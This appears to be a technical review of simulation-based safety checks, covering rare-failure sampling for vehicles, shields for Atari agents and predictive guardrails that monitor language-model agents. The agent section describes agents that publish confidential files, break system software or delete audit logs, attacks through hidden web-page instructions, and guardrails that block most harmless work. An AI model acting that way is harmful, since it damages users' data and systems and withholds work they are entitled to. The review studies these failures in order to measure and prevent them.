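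In each test, Sinha and colleagues gave every method the same number of simulator runs, between 50,000 and 100,000. The table shows the typical error over ten trials as a percentage of the true probability. For the two racing programs, this error includes only random variation between trials.

| Test | Failures per 100,000 runs | Plain sampling | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
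| Mountain car | 1.6 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 | 2.3 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | 24 | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| AttentionAgentRacer | about 2.5 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| WorldModelRacer | about 0.95 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

In the mountain car task, a small car has to climb a hill. Earlier researchers had proved that its neural-network controller succeeds from every starting position in a range, provided the car starts at rest. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random starting speed, which the proof did not cover, and the controller sometimes failed. The failures formed such an irregular region that splitting did worse than plain sampling.

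The rockets had to land within 15 metres of a target in gusty wind, with a failure rate below one in 100,000. Neural bridge sampling could show with confidence that even the better design missed this requirement, but plain sampling could not. The two racing programs had almost the same average score, 903 and 899, but one failed badly more than twice as often as the other. Even neural bridge sampling's estimates of their failure rates were typically off by a third to a half.

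### Searching for a likely crash

*Adaptive stress testing* looks for a likely way to crash and does not estimate how often crashes happen. A reinforcement-learning program controls the disturbances in the simulation. It receives a penalty if a run ends without a crash, and at every step it scores higher for more probable disturbances. It therefore learns to cause crashes with disturbances that are as probable as possible.

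Warner and colleagues used this method on the truck that had survived 2,000 plain simulations. The program could change only the truck's measurement of the other vehicle's position. After 1,000 training runs, which took about nine hours, it caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 test runs. This figure measures how effectively the program causes crashes, not the truck's ordinary crash rate.

The search tended to find the same kind of crash repeatedly, and the measurement errors it used were much less probable than those found by a second method, diffusion-based failure sampling. This method trains a generative model on the most dangerous 30% of runs and repeats the process with new samples. It caused only nine collisions in 300 test runs, but they were more varied. In four, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash, and Warner and colleagues attributed the other five to the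 planning software.

The number of crashes a search finds is also a poor measure of risk. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of 52 test scenarios of which only four were distinct, because the rest differed only in objects irrelevant to the car's driving. It criticises studies that report failure rates without evidence that these reflect real-world outcomes.

### Live checks and advance testing

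FORCE-OPT takes about 0.02 seconds per check, or 0.21 seconds with the fallback. At 20 metres per second, a car travels less than half a metre during the shorter check and about four metres during the longer one. The catalogue also lists Broadhurst's method as fast enough to use while driving, although its accuracy depends on the computing power available. *SAFER* (2026) describes a planner that, at each decision, scores 270 candidate action sequences by the collision risk a learned world model predicts for them.

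Detailed simulators are too slow to check an action before a vehicle takes it. The truck simulator took about 47 seconds per run, so a 59-run check of one action would take about 46 minutes on the same hardware. The racing simulations took up to a minute each, so 100,000 runs could take more than two months on one processor. Splitting, neural bridge sampling and adaptive stress testing, as used in these studies, are therefore tools for testing a system before it drives. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) said that they already use techniques similar to splitting in their tests, but that scenarios with many variables remain a challenge.

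Importance sampling could work in a live check if engineers prepared a good sampling distribution in advance. The weighted count adds very little time, but finding the distribution takes longer, and a distribution prepared for one traffic scene may miss the most likely crash in another. Some preparation carries over between similar scenes. When Warner and colleagues moved the other vehicle's cut-in point by five metres in either direction, their trained stress-testing program still caused a collision in every run. Engineers would have to repeat the search after each software update, because an update can change how the vehicle fails.

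## Game-playing agents that simulate with a learned model

A traffic simulator combines known physics with assumptions about people, but some agents have no equations to start from and must learn the whole simulator from experience. Researchers have developed safety checks for such agents largely on video games for the Atari 2600, a late-1970s console. Violations in a game harm nobody, and researchers can compare the learned simulator with an exact one, the emulator, which is a program that reproduces the console on a modern computer.

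### Searching an exact emulator

*Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) defines 43 safety properties for about 30 games and tests five well-known types of agent on them. All five types violated 24 of the properties, and only four properties held for every type. The agents sometimes met difficult requirements and failed easy ones. In the shooting game Assault, the player loses a life if the gun overheats from firing too often. Every agent let the gun overheat, although holding fire for a moment prevents it.

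Giacobbe and colleagues' remedy, bounded prescience shielding, runs the emulator forward before each move to explore the possible continuations. The agent then takes its highest-rated action among those that the search finds safe. Looking three steps ahead was enough to fix all the violated properties that they considered simple. Within that horizon the shield has no sampling or model error, because it doesn't sample and it runs the game itself rather than a model of it.

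However, the search soon becomes too large as it looks further ahead. The console allows 18 actions in every state, which gives 5,832 sequences of three actions, about 1.9 million of five, and more than 10³⁷ of thirty. A short search cannot catch violations that take longer to appear. In Bowling, for example, the ball misses the pins hundreds of frames (screen images) after the throw. The method also needs a perfect copy of the environment that it can run at will, and few systems outside computer games have one.

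### Sampling from a learned world model

Latent shielding, the method of *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, replaces the emulator with a world model that the agent learns as it plays. One neural network compresses each observation into a short list of numbers, called a latent state. Another uses the current latent state and the action to predict a probability distribution over the next latent state, so repeated simulations can end differently. A third network learns from labelled examples which latent states are violations. The shield can then simulate many futures without generating images.

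In the first tests, which did not use Atari games, an agent moved around a grid with unsafe squares and a car drove towards a cliff edge. On a fixed grid, the shield reduced violations from 2.25 to 0.30 per test episode, averaged over five trained agents. On randomly generated grids, it reduced them from 33.7 to 4.5. With a shield that searched the exact simulator, there were no violations on either kind of grid.

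The benefit during training was much smaller on the random grids, where violations fell only from 15,309 to 14,018. The agent has to commit some violations before it can learn to recognise them. If the third network starts by labelling every state unsafe, the shield also stops the agent from exploring, and the agent never collects the data that would correct the labels. The researchers therefore kept the shield off at the start of training and introduced it later.

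The samples were also very small. In the cliff task, the shield simulated ten futures and intervened if more than 15% of them, meaning at least two, were unsafe. Even with a perfect world model, an action with a 30% risk would pass this check about 15% of the time.

### Looking beyond the simulated horizon

Goodall and Belardinelli's approximate model-based shielding applies this approach to Atari games. It uses DreamerV3, a learning program that builds a world model and trains its policy on simulated experience. Its main addition is a *safety critic*, a neural network that estimates how much harm will follow from a given state if the agent carries on as usual.

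Goodall and Belardinelli illustrate the critic's purpose with a robot that steps onto a conveyor belt leading to a vat of acid. A two-step simulation ends while the robot is still on the belt, so it shows no violation. A critic can learn from experience that the belt itself is dangerous.

The check works as follows:

1. Encode the current screen and recent history as a latent state, and fix the proposed action as the first step.
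2. Run the world model for 15 steps, with the ordinary policy choosing each later action.
3. Predict a cost for each step, which should be 0 for a safe state and a fixed amount C for a violation. Add up the costs, discounting later ones slightly.
4. Add the estimated cost of everything after the simulation ends. Two critics make this estimate, and the shield uses the lower one to reduce false alarms.
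5. Mark the trajectory safe if the total is less than the discounted cost of one violation at step 30.
6. Repeat this 512 times. If at least 99% of the trajectories are safe, take the proposed action. Otherwise let the backup policy choose.

The critics thus extend the horizon from 15 steps to 30, or about two seconds of play, without any further simulation.

Step 5 can miss likely violations that come after the simulation ends. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023), which describes an earlier version of the method, uses a discount factor of 0.999 per step, so the cut-off is 0.999²⁹ × C, or 97% of C. Suppose every simulated future ends in a state from which there is a 50% chance of a violation. An accurate critic would estimate the remaining cost at about half of C. Because this is below the cut-off, the shield would mark all 512 futures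 safe and estimate the risk at zero, although it is about 50%. With this cut-off, the critics can detect later violations only if those violations are almost certain by the end of the simulation.

### What the sample size guarantees

The 99% requirement combines a permitted risk of 10% with a margin of nine percentage points for errors in the estimate. With a perfect simulator, the margin has to cover only sampling error. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the estimate is off by more than nine points is at most

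2 × exp(−2 × 512 × 0.09²) ≈ 0.0005.

With a learned model, half the margin is for model error, and the bound becomes

2 × exp(−2 × 512 × 0.045²) ≈ 0.25.

Even this weaker bound requires an accurate world model. The theorem measures accuracy by *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If a model gives a 70% chance of moving left and the true chance is 60%, the distance is 0.1. In every state, the distance between the predicted and real distributions of next states must be at most the margin divided by the number of steps, which here is 0.09/30 = 0.003.

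This requirement is demanding. In the Atari tests, the game ignored the agent's new action and repeated the previous one with probability 0.25. If a world model put this probability at 0.26, it would be off by 0.01, more than three times the limit, whenever the two actions lead to different states.

### How small errors add up

The limit per step is so strict because errors accumulate over a trajectory. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) prove this by running the real system and the model side by side from the same state. If their next-state distributions are a distance α apart, one can pair the random draws so that both runs move to the same state except with probability α. The chance that the runs separate within n steps is then at most nα. Until they separate, they agree on whether a violation has occurred, so the true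 and predicted violation probabilities differ by at most nα, which is 0.09 for 30 steps at 0.003 each.

Goodall and Belardinelli's 2023 proof puts the maximum difference at half this amount, but an example shows that the difference can be larger. Suppose the real game has a 0.3% chance of a fatal accident at every step, and the model omits this accident but is otherwise perfect. The distance is 0.003 per step. The model predicts no risk, while the true risk over 30 steps is 1 − 0.997³⁰, or 8.6%. That takes up nearly all of the nine-point margin, leaving almost nothing for sampling error. For the bound of 0.25 to hold, the distance has to be at most 0.0015 per step.

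If the model did meet this stricter condition, 512 samples would be more than enough. An exact binomial calculation shows that an action with a risk above 10% would then pass less than once in a million checks. Hoeffding's inequality gives a much looser bound because it greatly overstates the sampling error when so few trajectories contain a violation. At a distance of 0.003 per step, such an action could pass 29% of the time. At 0.01, the model could miss a risk of 26% entirely, and the action would then pass every time, however many futures the shield simulated.

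Nobody measured this distance in the games. Part of DreamerV3's training reduces a related measure of the gap between predicted and observed latent states, which tends to reduce the distance too. But the size of the remaining distance is still unknown, and DreamerV3 stops reducing the gap below a certain level, a technique called "free bits". Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that the condition is strong, and suggest that it may need to hold only in states that matter for safety.

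They do specify how much data is enough when a problem is small enough for the agent to count how often each action leads to each state. On a grid with four actions and four possible next states, getting the estimated probabilities within a distance of 0.003 of the true ones at 95% confidence requires over 11 million trials of every action in a state. A full training run in the Atari games lasted 10 million steps. The formula is conservative, since estimating a single probability of 0.25 to within 0.003 takes only about 80,000 trials. A neural network can also apply what it learns in one state to similar states, but the formula does not cover this.

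The theorem also assumes that the shield correctly detects whether a trajectory contains a violation. In practice, detection depends on the learned cost predictor and the critics, and their mistakes add to the errors above.

### Results on five Atari games

Goodall and Belardinelli trained DreamerV3 on five games with and without the shield. They also trained it with a Lagrangian penalty, which discourages violations during training without blocking any actions. They compared these agents with IQN and Rainbow, which learn without a world model and had neither the shield nor the penalty. The table shows total violations during training, from a single run in each case.

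| Game | DreamerV3 | DreamerV3 with shield | DreamerV3 with penalty | IQN | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 16,802 | 24,462 | 24,019 |
| DoubleDunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 359,018 | 188,363 | did not converge |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 174,217 | 129,012 | 108,000 |
| KungFuMaster | 427,476 | 10,936 | 567,559 | 284,909 | 612,762 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 64,679 | 53,516 | 67,101 |

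The shield reduced violations by 97% in KungFuMaster and 92% in DoubleDunk. Reductions this large are unlikely to be due to chance, even with one run per game. The 21% reduction in the racing game Enduro is much less convincing, and IQN and Rainbow had fewer violations there without a shield. Goodall and Belardinelli do not know why, but suggest that DreamerV3 may be less suited to this game.

The choice of agent can matter as much as the shield. In the tests of the earlier version, DreamerV2 had 11,726 violations in Assault without a shield, fewer than DreamerV3 had with one. The shield reduced DreamerV2's total to 8,579. The comparison between the two agents is only rough because it comes from separate experiments, again with one run each.

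The permitted risk was 10% over 30 steps, but in Enduro the shielded agent averaged about 0.4 violations per 30 steps. The limit clearly did not describe how often violations occurred in that game. This does not prove that the check was failing, since one crash may count as a violation at several steps and the backup policy can also cause violations.

The shield offers little protection early in training, which may be part of the explanation. The world model, the critics and the backup policy all start with no knowledge of the game. The backup policy trains inside the same world model as the ordinary policy, so it cannot learn to avoid a danger that the model leaves out. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest starting with existing data or expert demonstrations, which would help only with dangers that somebody has already recorded.

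The shielded agent's best score was about the same as or higher than plain DreamerV3's in all five games. In Seaquest, it was 145,550, compared with 4,860 for DreamerV3. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the games, in which avoiding violations usually helps the player score.

### When the task and the shield conflict

Safety and reward conflict more often in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach a goal without entering hazardous areas. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) extended their method to these tasks in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*. The robot receives camera images and controls its movement with continuous values, whereas an Atari agent chooses from a fixed list of actions.

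The original shield gave erratic results. Goodall and Belardinelli think this was because the two policies worked against each other. If the shortest route crosses a hazard, the ordinary policy keeps steering towards the hazard and the backup policy keeps braking. The ordinary policy never learns to take another route, because its training doesn't account for the shield.

They therefore penalized the ordinary policy for predicted violations, and compared the combination of shield and penalty with DreamerV3 using a Lagrangian penalty and no shield. The table shows averages over five runs for the simplest of their three penalties.

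| Task | Violations with shield | Violations without shield | Reward with shield | Reward without shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 9,354 | 24,996 | 17.3 | 19.2 |
| PointGoal2 | 29,720 | 52,157 | 10.6 | 15.8 |
| CarGoal1 | 11,423 | 28,639 | 8.9 | 11.2 |

The shielded robots had between 43% and 63% fewer violations but learned the tasks more slowly. In runs ten times longer on PointGoal1, performance became unstable with the simplest penalty. It was more stable with the other two penalties, which also reduce how much the policy learns from rewards that involve unsafe behaviour.

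The 2024 paper also restates the condition on the world model in terms of Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions, which has a simple form for many continuous systems. With the Atari settings, the limit would be 4.5 millionths per step. By a standard inequality, this keeps the total variation distance below 0.0015, so the new condition is strict enough to support the bound of 0.25. Goodall and Belardinelli say that a model may meet the condition only once the agent has explored the whole state space sufficiently. A robot learning in the real world might therefore have to explore the hazards too.

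### Planning against every plausible model

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, including Belardinelli, object that shields based on learned dynamics generally lack finite-sample guarantees, and cite the 2024 paper as an example. Goodall and Belardinelli's theorem gives the number of simulations needed if the world model is accurate enough. It does not give the amount of data needed to reach that accuracy, except in the small countable problems.

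Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a range of plausible models instead of a single learned one. They try every action many times in every state and count how often each next state follows. From these counts, they compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of each possible next state. The intervals are wide enough that, with 95% confidence, they all contain the true probabilities. The shield then plans against the most harmful model that fits within the intervals.

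One test used a grid of 225 cells with five actions, where the agent slips in a random direction 10% of the time. There are up to 5,625 probabilities to estimate, so each interval has to be much wider than an ordinary 95% interval. The shield would have to allow for a slip rate of about 15% after 1,000 trials of an action and about 11% after 20,000, so it becomes less restrictive with more data. A shield that used only the best estimate could be too permissive when data are scarce.

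The shield treats the permitted violation probability as a budget. It allows an action only if the risk that remains afterwards, averaged over the possible next states of the worst plausible model, stays within the current budget. This prevents the problem described in the first section, where a shield repeatedly approves the same risky action because it assumes each time that the agent will act cautiously from then on. If the true probabilities lie within the intervals, every policy that follows the shield stays within the permitted risk for the whole run, however long it lasts, during training and afterwards.

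The tests covered a media-streaming problem, the grid with bombs to avoid, and a small version of Pacman with one ghost. The robust shields met the required safety level in all of them. A shield that treated the best estimate as the true model often missed that level when it had a small or moderate number of samples, although it frequently earned more reward. The comparison shows that trusting a learned model too early can be unsafe, but it did not include Goodall and Belardinelli's sampled shield.

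The experiments are too small to confirm the stricter safety levels, so the case for the method depends mainly on its proof. Each measurement used 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs. Even 45 episodes without a violation would show only that the risk is below 6.4% at 95% confidence, and the limit for one task was 1%.

The proof requires a lot of data. The experiments used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. At 20,000, the grid alone would take 22.5 million simulated steps, more than twice as many as a full Atari run. Collecting the samples also requires a simulator that can start from any state, including dangerous ones, and the guarantee applies to the real system only if that simulator is accurate. With too few samples, the ranges can be so wide that no policy meets the safety requirement, as happened in a version of Pacman where the player sometimes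 slipped. No amount of data can rule out a transition that has never occurred, so the user must either know which transitions are possible or assume a minimum probability for each one.

The method also needs a small number of states, and the shields' models had between 225 and 4,950. The researchers kept the Pacman model to 4,624 by leaving out the coins, which affect the score but not the danger from the ghost. An Atari console has 128 bytes of memory, enough for about 10³⁰⁸ different states. Using this shield on an Atari game would first require a similarly small description of the game that still contains everything relevant to safety.

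## Software agents that predict the consequences of their actions

A software agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands, edit files, fill in web forms and send messages. Its surroundings are harder to simulate than an Atari game because they can include almost any program, website or person. In 2026, several research groups built guardrails that check an agent's actions by using another neural network to predict their consequences.

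Many earlier guardrails judge only whether an action looks harmful in itself, so they can miss harm that appears only later. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. Each step looks routine, but together they publish a confidential document. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that changes a computer's own version of Python to get a project running. The project then works, but system programs that relied on the old version break.

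### Four predictive guardrails

SafePred checks the actions proposed by agents that operate a desktop computer or a browser. A language model receives a description of the screen, the proposed action, the task, the agent's plan and a list of safety policies. The model predicts what the screen will show next and how the action will affect the rest of the task, for example by creating an obstacle that nobody can undo. It then lists the policies the action would violate, and a fixed rule turns the list into a risk score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the agent receives the forecast, revises its plan and proposes another action.

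With GPT-4o as the agent, SafePred raised compliance with the policies from 87% to 99% on OS-Harm, a set of desktop tasks, and from 54.8% to 97.6% on WASP, where web pages contain hidden instructions from an attacker. The agent also completed more tasks. The evidence that SafePred prevents delayed harm is weaker. On the OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, the agent already complied 93.2% of the time without SafePred. SafePred raised this to 100%. A general safety warning in the prompt did too, but the agent completed only 2.3% of the tasks when given that warning.

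*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety system for agents that operate phones. The system first refuses openly malicious requests. Before each tap or swipe, a model then looks at the screenshot, describes the next screen in words and labels the action safe or unsafe. An unsafe label ends the task. The researchers tested the system on 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk tasks. Refusing high-risk tasks made up 80% of the score, and completing low-risk tasks made up 20%. SeerGuard raised one agent's score from 0.191 to 0.596. The published scores imply that this agent refused about 66% of the high-risk tasks, up from 13%, but completed only 34% of the low-risk ones, down from 42%. In a separate test, the model correctly answered 76.2% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen, compared with 83.2% for people.

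JANUS is a method for training a guardrail to use forecasts when judging safety. The trained model reads the record of the agent's work so far and writes a paragraph about what the agent will probably do next. It then uses this forecast to give one of three verdicts: safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. Only an unsafe verdict blocks the action. During training, the model writes eight forecasts for each unfinished run and eight verdicts for each forecast. A forecast earns a reward for matching the rest of the recorded run and for leading to correct verdicts. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks succeeded or other unsafe outcomes occurred in 7.1% of cases, averaged over four benchmarks. The rate was 39.7% without a guardrail and averaged 23.0% with six other defences.

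DreamGuard compresses the history into a latent state and draws one possible next state for the proposed action, as the world models in the Atari experiments do, rather than writing a forecast. One network scores the immediate danger, another scores the danger building up over the run, and the guardrail combines both with recent scores. A check takes about 25 milliseconds, compared with more than seven seconds for SafePred in the same tests. On the benchmark that supplied its training data, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe test runs. That percentage would match 26 of 27 runs, in which case the true miss rate could be as high as 16% at 95% confidence. On another benchmark, it intervened in time in only 34.8% of unsafe runs.

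Lin and colleagues also retested SafePred and found that it flagged between 15% and 38% of unsafe runs, depending on the benchmark. These figures are not directly comparable with SafePred's compliance rates, which also count tasks where the agent would have behaved safely anyway, but the contrast still shows how much such results depend on the test.

### One forecast instead of many

None of the four guardrails counts violations over many simulated futures before an action.

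| Guardrail | Prediction before each action | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| SafePred | One text forecast, covering short- and long-term effects | Risk score compared with a threshold |
| SeerGuard | One text description of the next screen | Safe or unsafe |
| JANUS | One text forecast of the agent's next steps | Safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe |
| DreamGuard | One randomly drawn latent state | Risk scores that lead to pass, hold or block |

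Even with a perfect simulator, a single simulated run without a failure rules out only failure risks above 95%, at 95% confidence. An action with a 50% chance of disaster would pass this check half the time. A written forecast may not even be a random sample of the possible outcomes. If it describes the most typical outcome, an action that leaks data one time in ten can be forecast as safe every time.

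A risk score can be read as a probability only if someone has compared scores with outcomes. DreamGuard calibrates its thresholds by conformal prediction, but only on safe runs, which limits false alarms but not missed hazards. Even the limit on false alarms holds only for data similar to those runs. The false-alarm rate was 3.7% on the original benchmark and 29.4% on AgentDojo, a set of tasks with hidden instructions from attackers.

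Developers can put a statistical bound on the guardrail's average miss rate by applying the zero-failure rule to dangerous actions drawn independently from the agent's real work. Even if that average is low, the guardrail may still miss one kind of danger every time.

Sampling many forecasts from the same predictor would help only with its random mistakes. Suppose each forecast has a 20% chance of missing a real danger. If the misses are independent, three forecasts all miss it in only 0.8% of cases. But if the misses happen because the predictor lacks a necessary fact in 20% of cases, such as that a folder is public, all the forecasts miss the danger in those cases, whether there are three or 3,000.

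In *R-WoM*, Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) found signs of such missing knowledge in three language models. The models picked the correct next screen from two options 77% to 86% of the time when given a screen and an action. When they had to plan a whole task, only 50% to 65% of their plans matched the correct procedure for the software. This rose to 85% to 95% when they had relevant passages from the manual. Much of the problem was therefore that the models lacked facts about particular programs, which asking the same model again would not supply.

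### Steering to a safe action

Most of these guardrails stop the agent or ask it to try again. Stopping can cause harm, for example if the agent is steering a car towards an obstacle. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces ReGuard, which replaces an unsafe action with one of its own. ReGuard applies value-based safety filters from robotics to agents that read and write text.

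The developer first defines a margin ℓ that is negative when the system has failed. For a shopping agent, ℓ is the user's budget minus the total in the cart. The value of a situation z is then

V(z) = max over policies of (min over time of ℓ),

which is the closest the agent will come to failure if it does its best from now on. If V is negative, even the best policy will fail. A small language model learns to estimate this value for each possible action by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The agent's action goes ahead if its estimated value is positive. Otherwise ReGuard chooses the action with the highest value.

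One test shows why the later steps matter. The agent had to bring the total of an overfull cart below $50 but could remove only five items before checkout. A one-step check would count removing a cheap item as progress because it lowers the total, but doing so may leave too few removals for the expensive items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, the untrained version of the same model with five, and GPT-4o, without special training, with seven. Eight carts are too few to show which method is better.

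The driving results are clearer. From a text description of the road, ReGuard steered a simulated vehicle safely to its goal in 77.3% of trips, compared with 39.5% for the best general-purpose language model. A version with direct access to the vehicle's exact position reached 85.2%. ReGuard's main weakness was overestimating its fallback's ability to recover. It identified only 56% of the actions from which the fallback would fail. Unlike ReGuard, model predictive shielding reduces this problem by simulating the fallback before approving each action.

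Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that training requires a simulator with reliable information about outcomes, which many kinds of software work still lack. ReGuard also learns one fixed definition of failure, so a new spending rule may require retraining.

### Three degrees of reliance on prediction

Better safety scores do not show whether the forecasts caused the improvement. In November 2026, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested this with seven models in two environments. HarnessAudit contains digital work with rules about which tools, records and information an agent may use. IS-Bench contains simulated household tasks, such as pouring water near a power strip. All seven models made predictions about recorded runs, and four of them also acted as agents under three conditions:

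- **No prediction:** the agent acts without forecasts.
- **Optional prediction:** the agent can ask for a forecast and is free to ignore it.
- **Mandatory prediction:** a gate checks each eligible action and returns it for revision if the predicted risk is too high.

In the main comparison, the same model acted and predicted, making a single forecast in the style of SafePred. Each cell below gives the results without prediction, with optional prediction and with mandatory prediction, in that order. "Safe success" is the percentage of runs confirmed as both successful and safe.

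| Agent | Digital: safety adherence | Digital: task completion | Household: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

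Mandatory checks raised safety adherence on the digital tasks by 2.7 to 10.1 points for all four agents, but three of them completed less of their work. On the household tasks, safe success rose by 12.6 points for Gemini and fell for the other three.

The falls of 0.6 points for Qwen and 1.5 for GPT-5.6-Terra are weak evidence of harm, and they give no sign of a benefit. In the household tasks, Terra never used the optional predictor, yet its safe success was 5.5 points lower when the predictor was available. A difference of that size can therefore arise without any forecast, by chance or because the extra tool changes the prompt. GLM's fall of 7.1 points is harder to dismiss.

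When prediction was optional, the agents asked for a forecast in 25% to 47% of the digital runs. They usually changed their next action afterwards, but the recorded rate of changing an unsafe action to a safe one was only 0% to 20%. In several cases, an agent took a forecast of zero risk as confirmation of its existing plan.

Mandatory checking increased the average number of tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) used per digital task from 135,000 without prediction to about 850,000, a 6.3-fold increase. On household tasks, token use rose 3.2-fold.

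Mandatory checks improved Qwen's digital safety adherence less when another model made the forecasts, even though a different predictor might have different blind spots. The gain was 8.3 points with Qwen's own forecasts, 2.7 with Gemini's, and 3.7 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash's.

### Missed risks at longer horizons

Zhao and colleagues also tested the predictors on recorded runs, where the predictions could not influence the agents. Each predictor predicted whether the current action, or a particular action up to six steps ahead in the digital tasks and three in the household ones, would break a rule.

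Accuracy was a misleading measure because most actions were harmless. If 5% of actions are risky, a predictor that labels every action safe is 95% accurate but catches none of the risky ones. Recall, the share of risky actions that the predictor catches, is more informative. It tended to fall beyond the first action, even when accuracy stayed about the same. However, recall stayed fairly stable for Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate agents' environments, when it judged the later action directly.

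Model error accumulates over longer horizons, as it did in the Atari world models, but the test itself may cause part of the decline. To judge the sixth action, a predictor has to guess the agent's intervening choices. The recording contains only one sequence of choices, so a sensible warning about another sequence counts as a mistake. Knowledge of the rules also affected results in the household tasks, where recall was particularly weak when predictors received only general safety advice or rules extracted from other examples.

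### Do the forecasts matter?

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the content of a forecast affects safety by altering forecasts before the gate and the agent used them. In some versions, they removed the explanation, damaged it or replaced it with unrelated text. In another, they reversed the whole forecast, so that the gate treated actions predicted to be dangerous as safe, and vice versa. The table shows the digital results for Qwen.

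| Feedback | Safety adherence | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed forecast | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result from a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Reversing the forecasts produced the highest safety score and almost no finished work. Most proposed actions are harmless, so the reversed forecasts make the gate block most of them. The safety score starts at 100 and loses points for violations, so an agent that does nothing would score 100. Gemini scored 100 in this condition and completed 4.7% of its work. A guardrail can therefore get a high safety score just by blocking actions, so that score means little without the completion score.

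When the explanations were replaced with unrelated ones, the gate kept the predictor's original judgement of whether the action was risky, and only the text shown to the agent changed. The result suggests that Qwen did not need the explanation to stay safe, but it does not show that the judgement was useless. For Gemini, removing, damaging or replacing the explanation reduced both safety and task completion.

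Tests of JANUS give some evidence that forecasts can help a model trained to use them. When Xiong and colleagues removed the forecast that precedes the verdict, average attack success on three benchmarks rose from 7.2% to 12.3%. With a summary of what actually happened next, the rate was 5.2%. Zhao and colleagues tested a more general design, in which the acting model had no special training in using forecasts.

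In one household run, a dangerous action was correctly blocked at first but passed on a second attempt, a new form of the problem of repeated attempts. The gate stopped an agent from pouring water beside a live power strip and advised it to switch the strip off. The simulated strip had no switch, so the agent proposed pouring again. The predictor then gave a risk of 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, although the danger had not changed. The gate let the action through, and the run failed its safety check.

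In the last condition, the gate could run the proposed action in a *sandbox*, a separate copy of the environment, and check the result. This removed prediction errors about the tested step, but violations still occurred. Compared with normal forecasts, the sandbox raised safety adherence by about ten points for Gemini and slightly lowered it for Qwen and GLM.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that correct evidence about one action does not guarantee safe decisions later. The short horizon is another possible explanation, because a harmless step can lead to a violation several actions later. The sandbox also reports only violations that its rules cover.

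### Defining the forbidden region

A simulated future is useful only if the checker can tell whether it contains a violation. For a drone near a building, the checker can use geometry. For software, developers can write policies in ordinary language and have a language model apply them, as in SafePred, or define a condition that a program can calculate, such as ReGuard's budget. Written policies cover more kinds of harm, but the language model's mistakes then affect the number of violations counted. Under the zero-failure rule, wrongly flagging one simulation is enough to block a harmless action.

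Payments are the easiest case, because amounts and payees are exact. The forbidden region could contain every state in which the agent has spent more than the user authorised or paid somebody the user did not approve. Defining the region by screens is difficult, as SeerGuard's training data show. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the user asks the agent to buy a white T-shirt and the agent clicks the checkout button. The click is labelled unsafe because it leads to the payment page, although the user asked for the purchase and no money has moved. A checker can tell an authorised purchase from an unauthorised one only if the state includes what the user permitted.

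The two main dangers for files are loss and exposure. A deletion might count as a violation if no restorable copy remains, and a change in access if somebody without permission can now read the file. The second rule would catch the public link in the example from Lin and colleagues, but only if the file keeps its confidential status when the agent moves, copies or renames it. Some losses cause no visible harm for a long time. Chen and colleagues mention an agent that deletes logs, which makes later audits impossible. An audit may be months away, far beyond what a simulation can practically cover, so the developer has to forbid the state in which the logs are gone and no copy exists.

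Whether a message does harm depends on its content, its recipient and whether it has left the system. A draft can contain almost anything without harm, but the agent usually cannot take back a sent message. Xiong and colleagues list turning a draft, preview or test into a real message, payment or deletion as a separate type of failure. Harmful content is harder to define. A program can search a report for names and identity numbers, but the details of a complaint could identify an anonymous complainant without either, as the agent recognised in one of Zhao and colleagues' recorded cases.

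Some rules govern access rather than outcomes. In another of their examples, the predictor found no personal data in a compliance report and gave it zero risk. The agent filed the report, and the evaluator recorded a violation of a rule about access to other cases. The predictor may have been right about the report's content and still missed the access violation.

### What a sandbox can and cannot reproduce

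*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of simulators for language-model agents, distinguishes free-text descriptions, structured records and executable code. Free text can describe almost anything but does little to prevent contradictions. Code is more reproducible and enforces its own rules, but only where those rules are precise. A sandbox goes further by running the real software on a copy of the real data.

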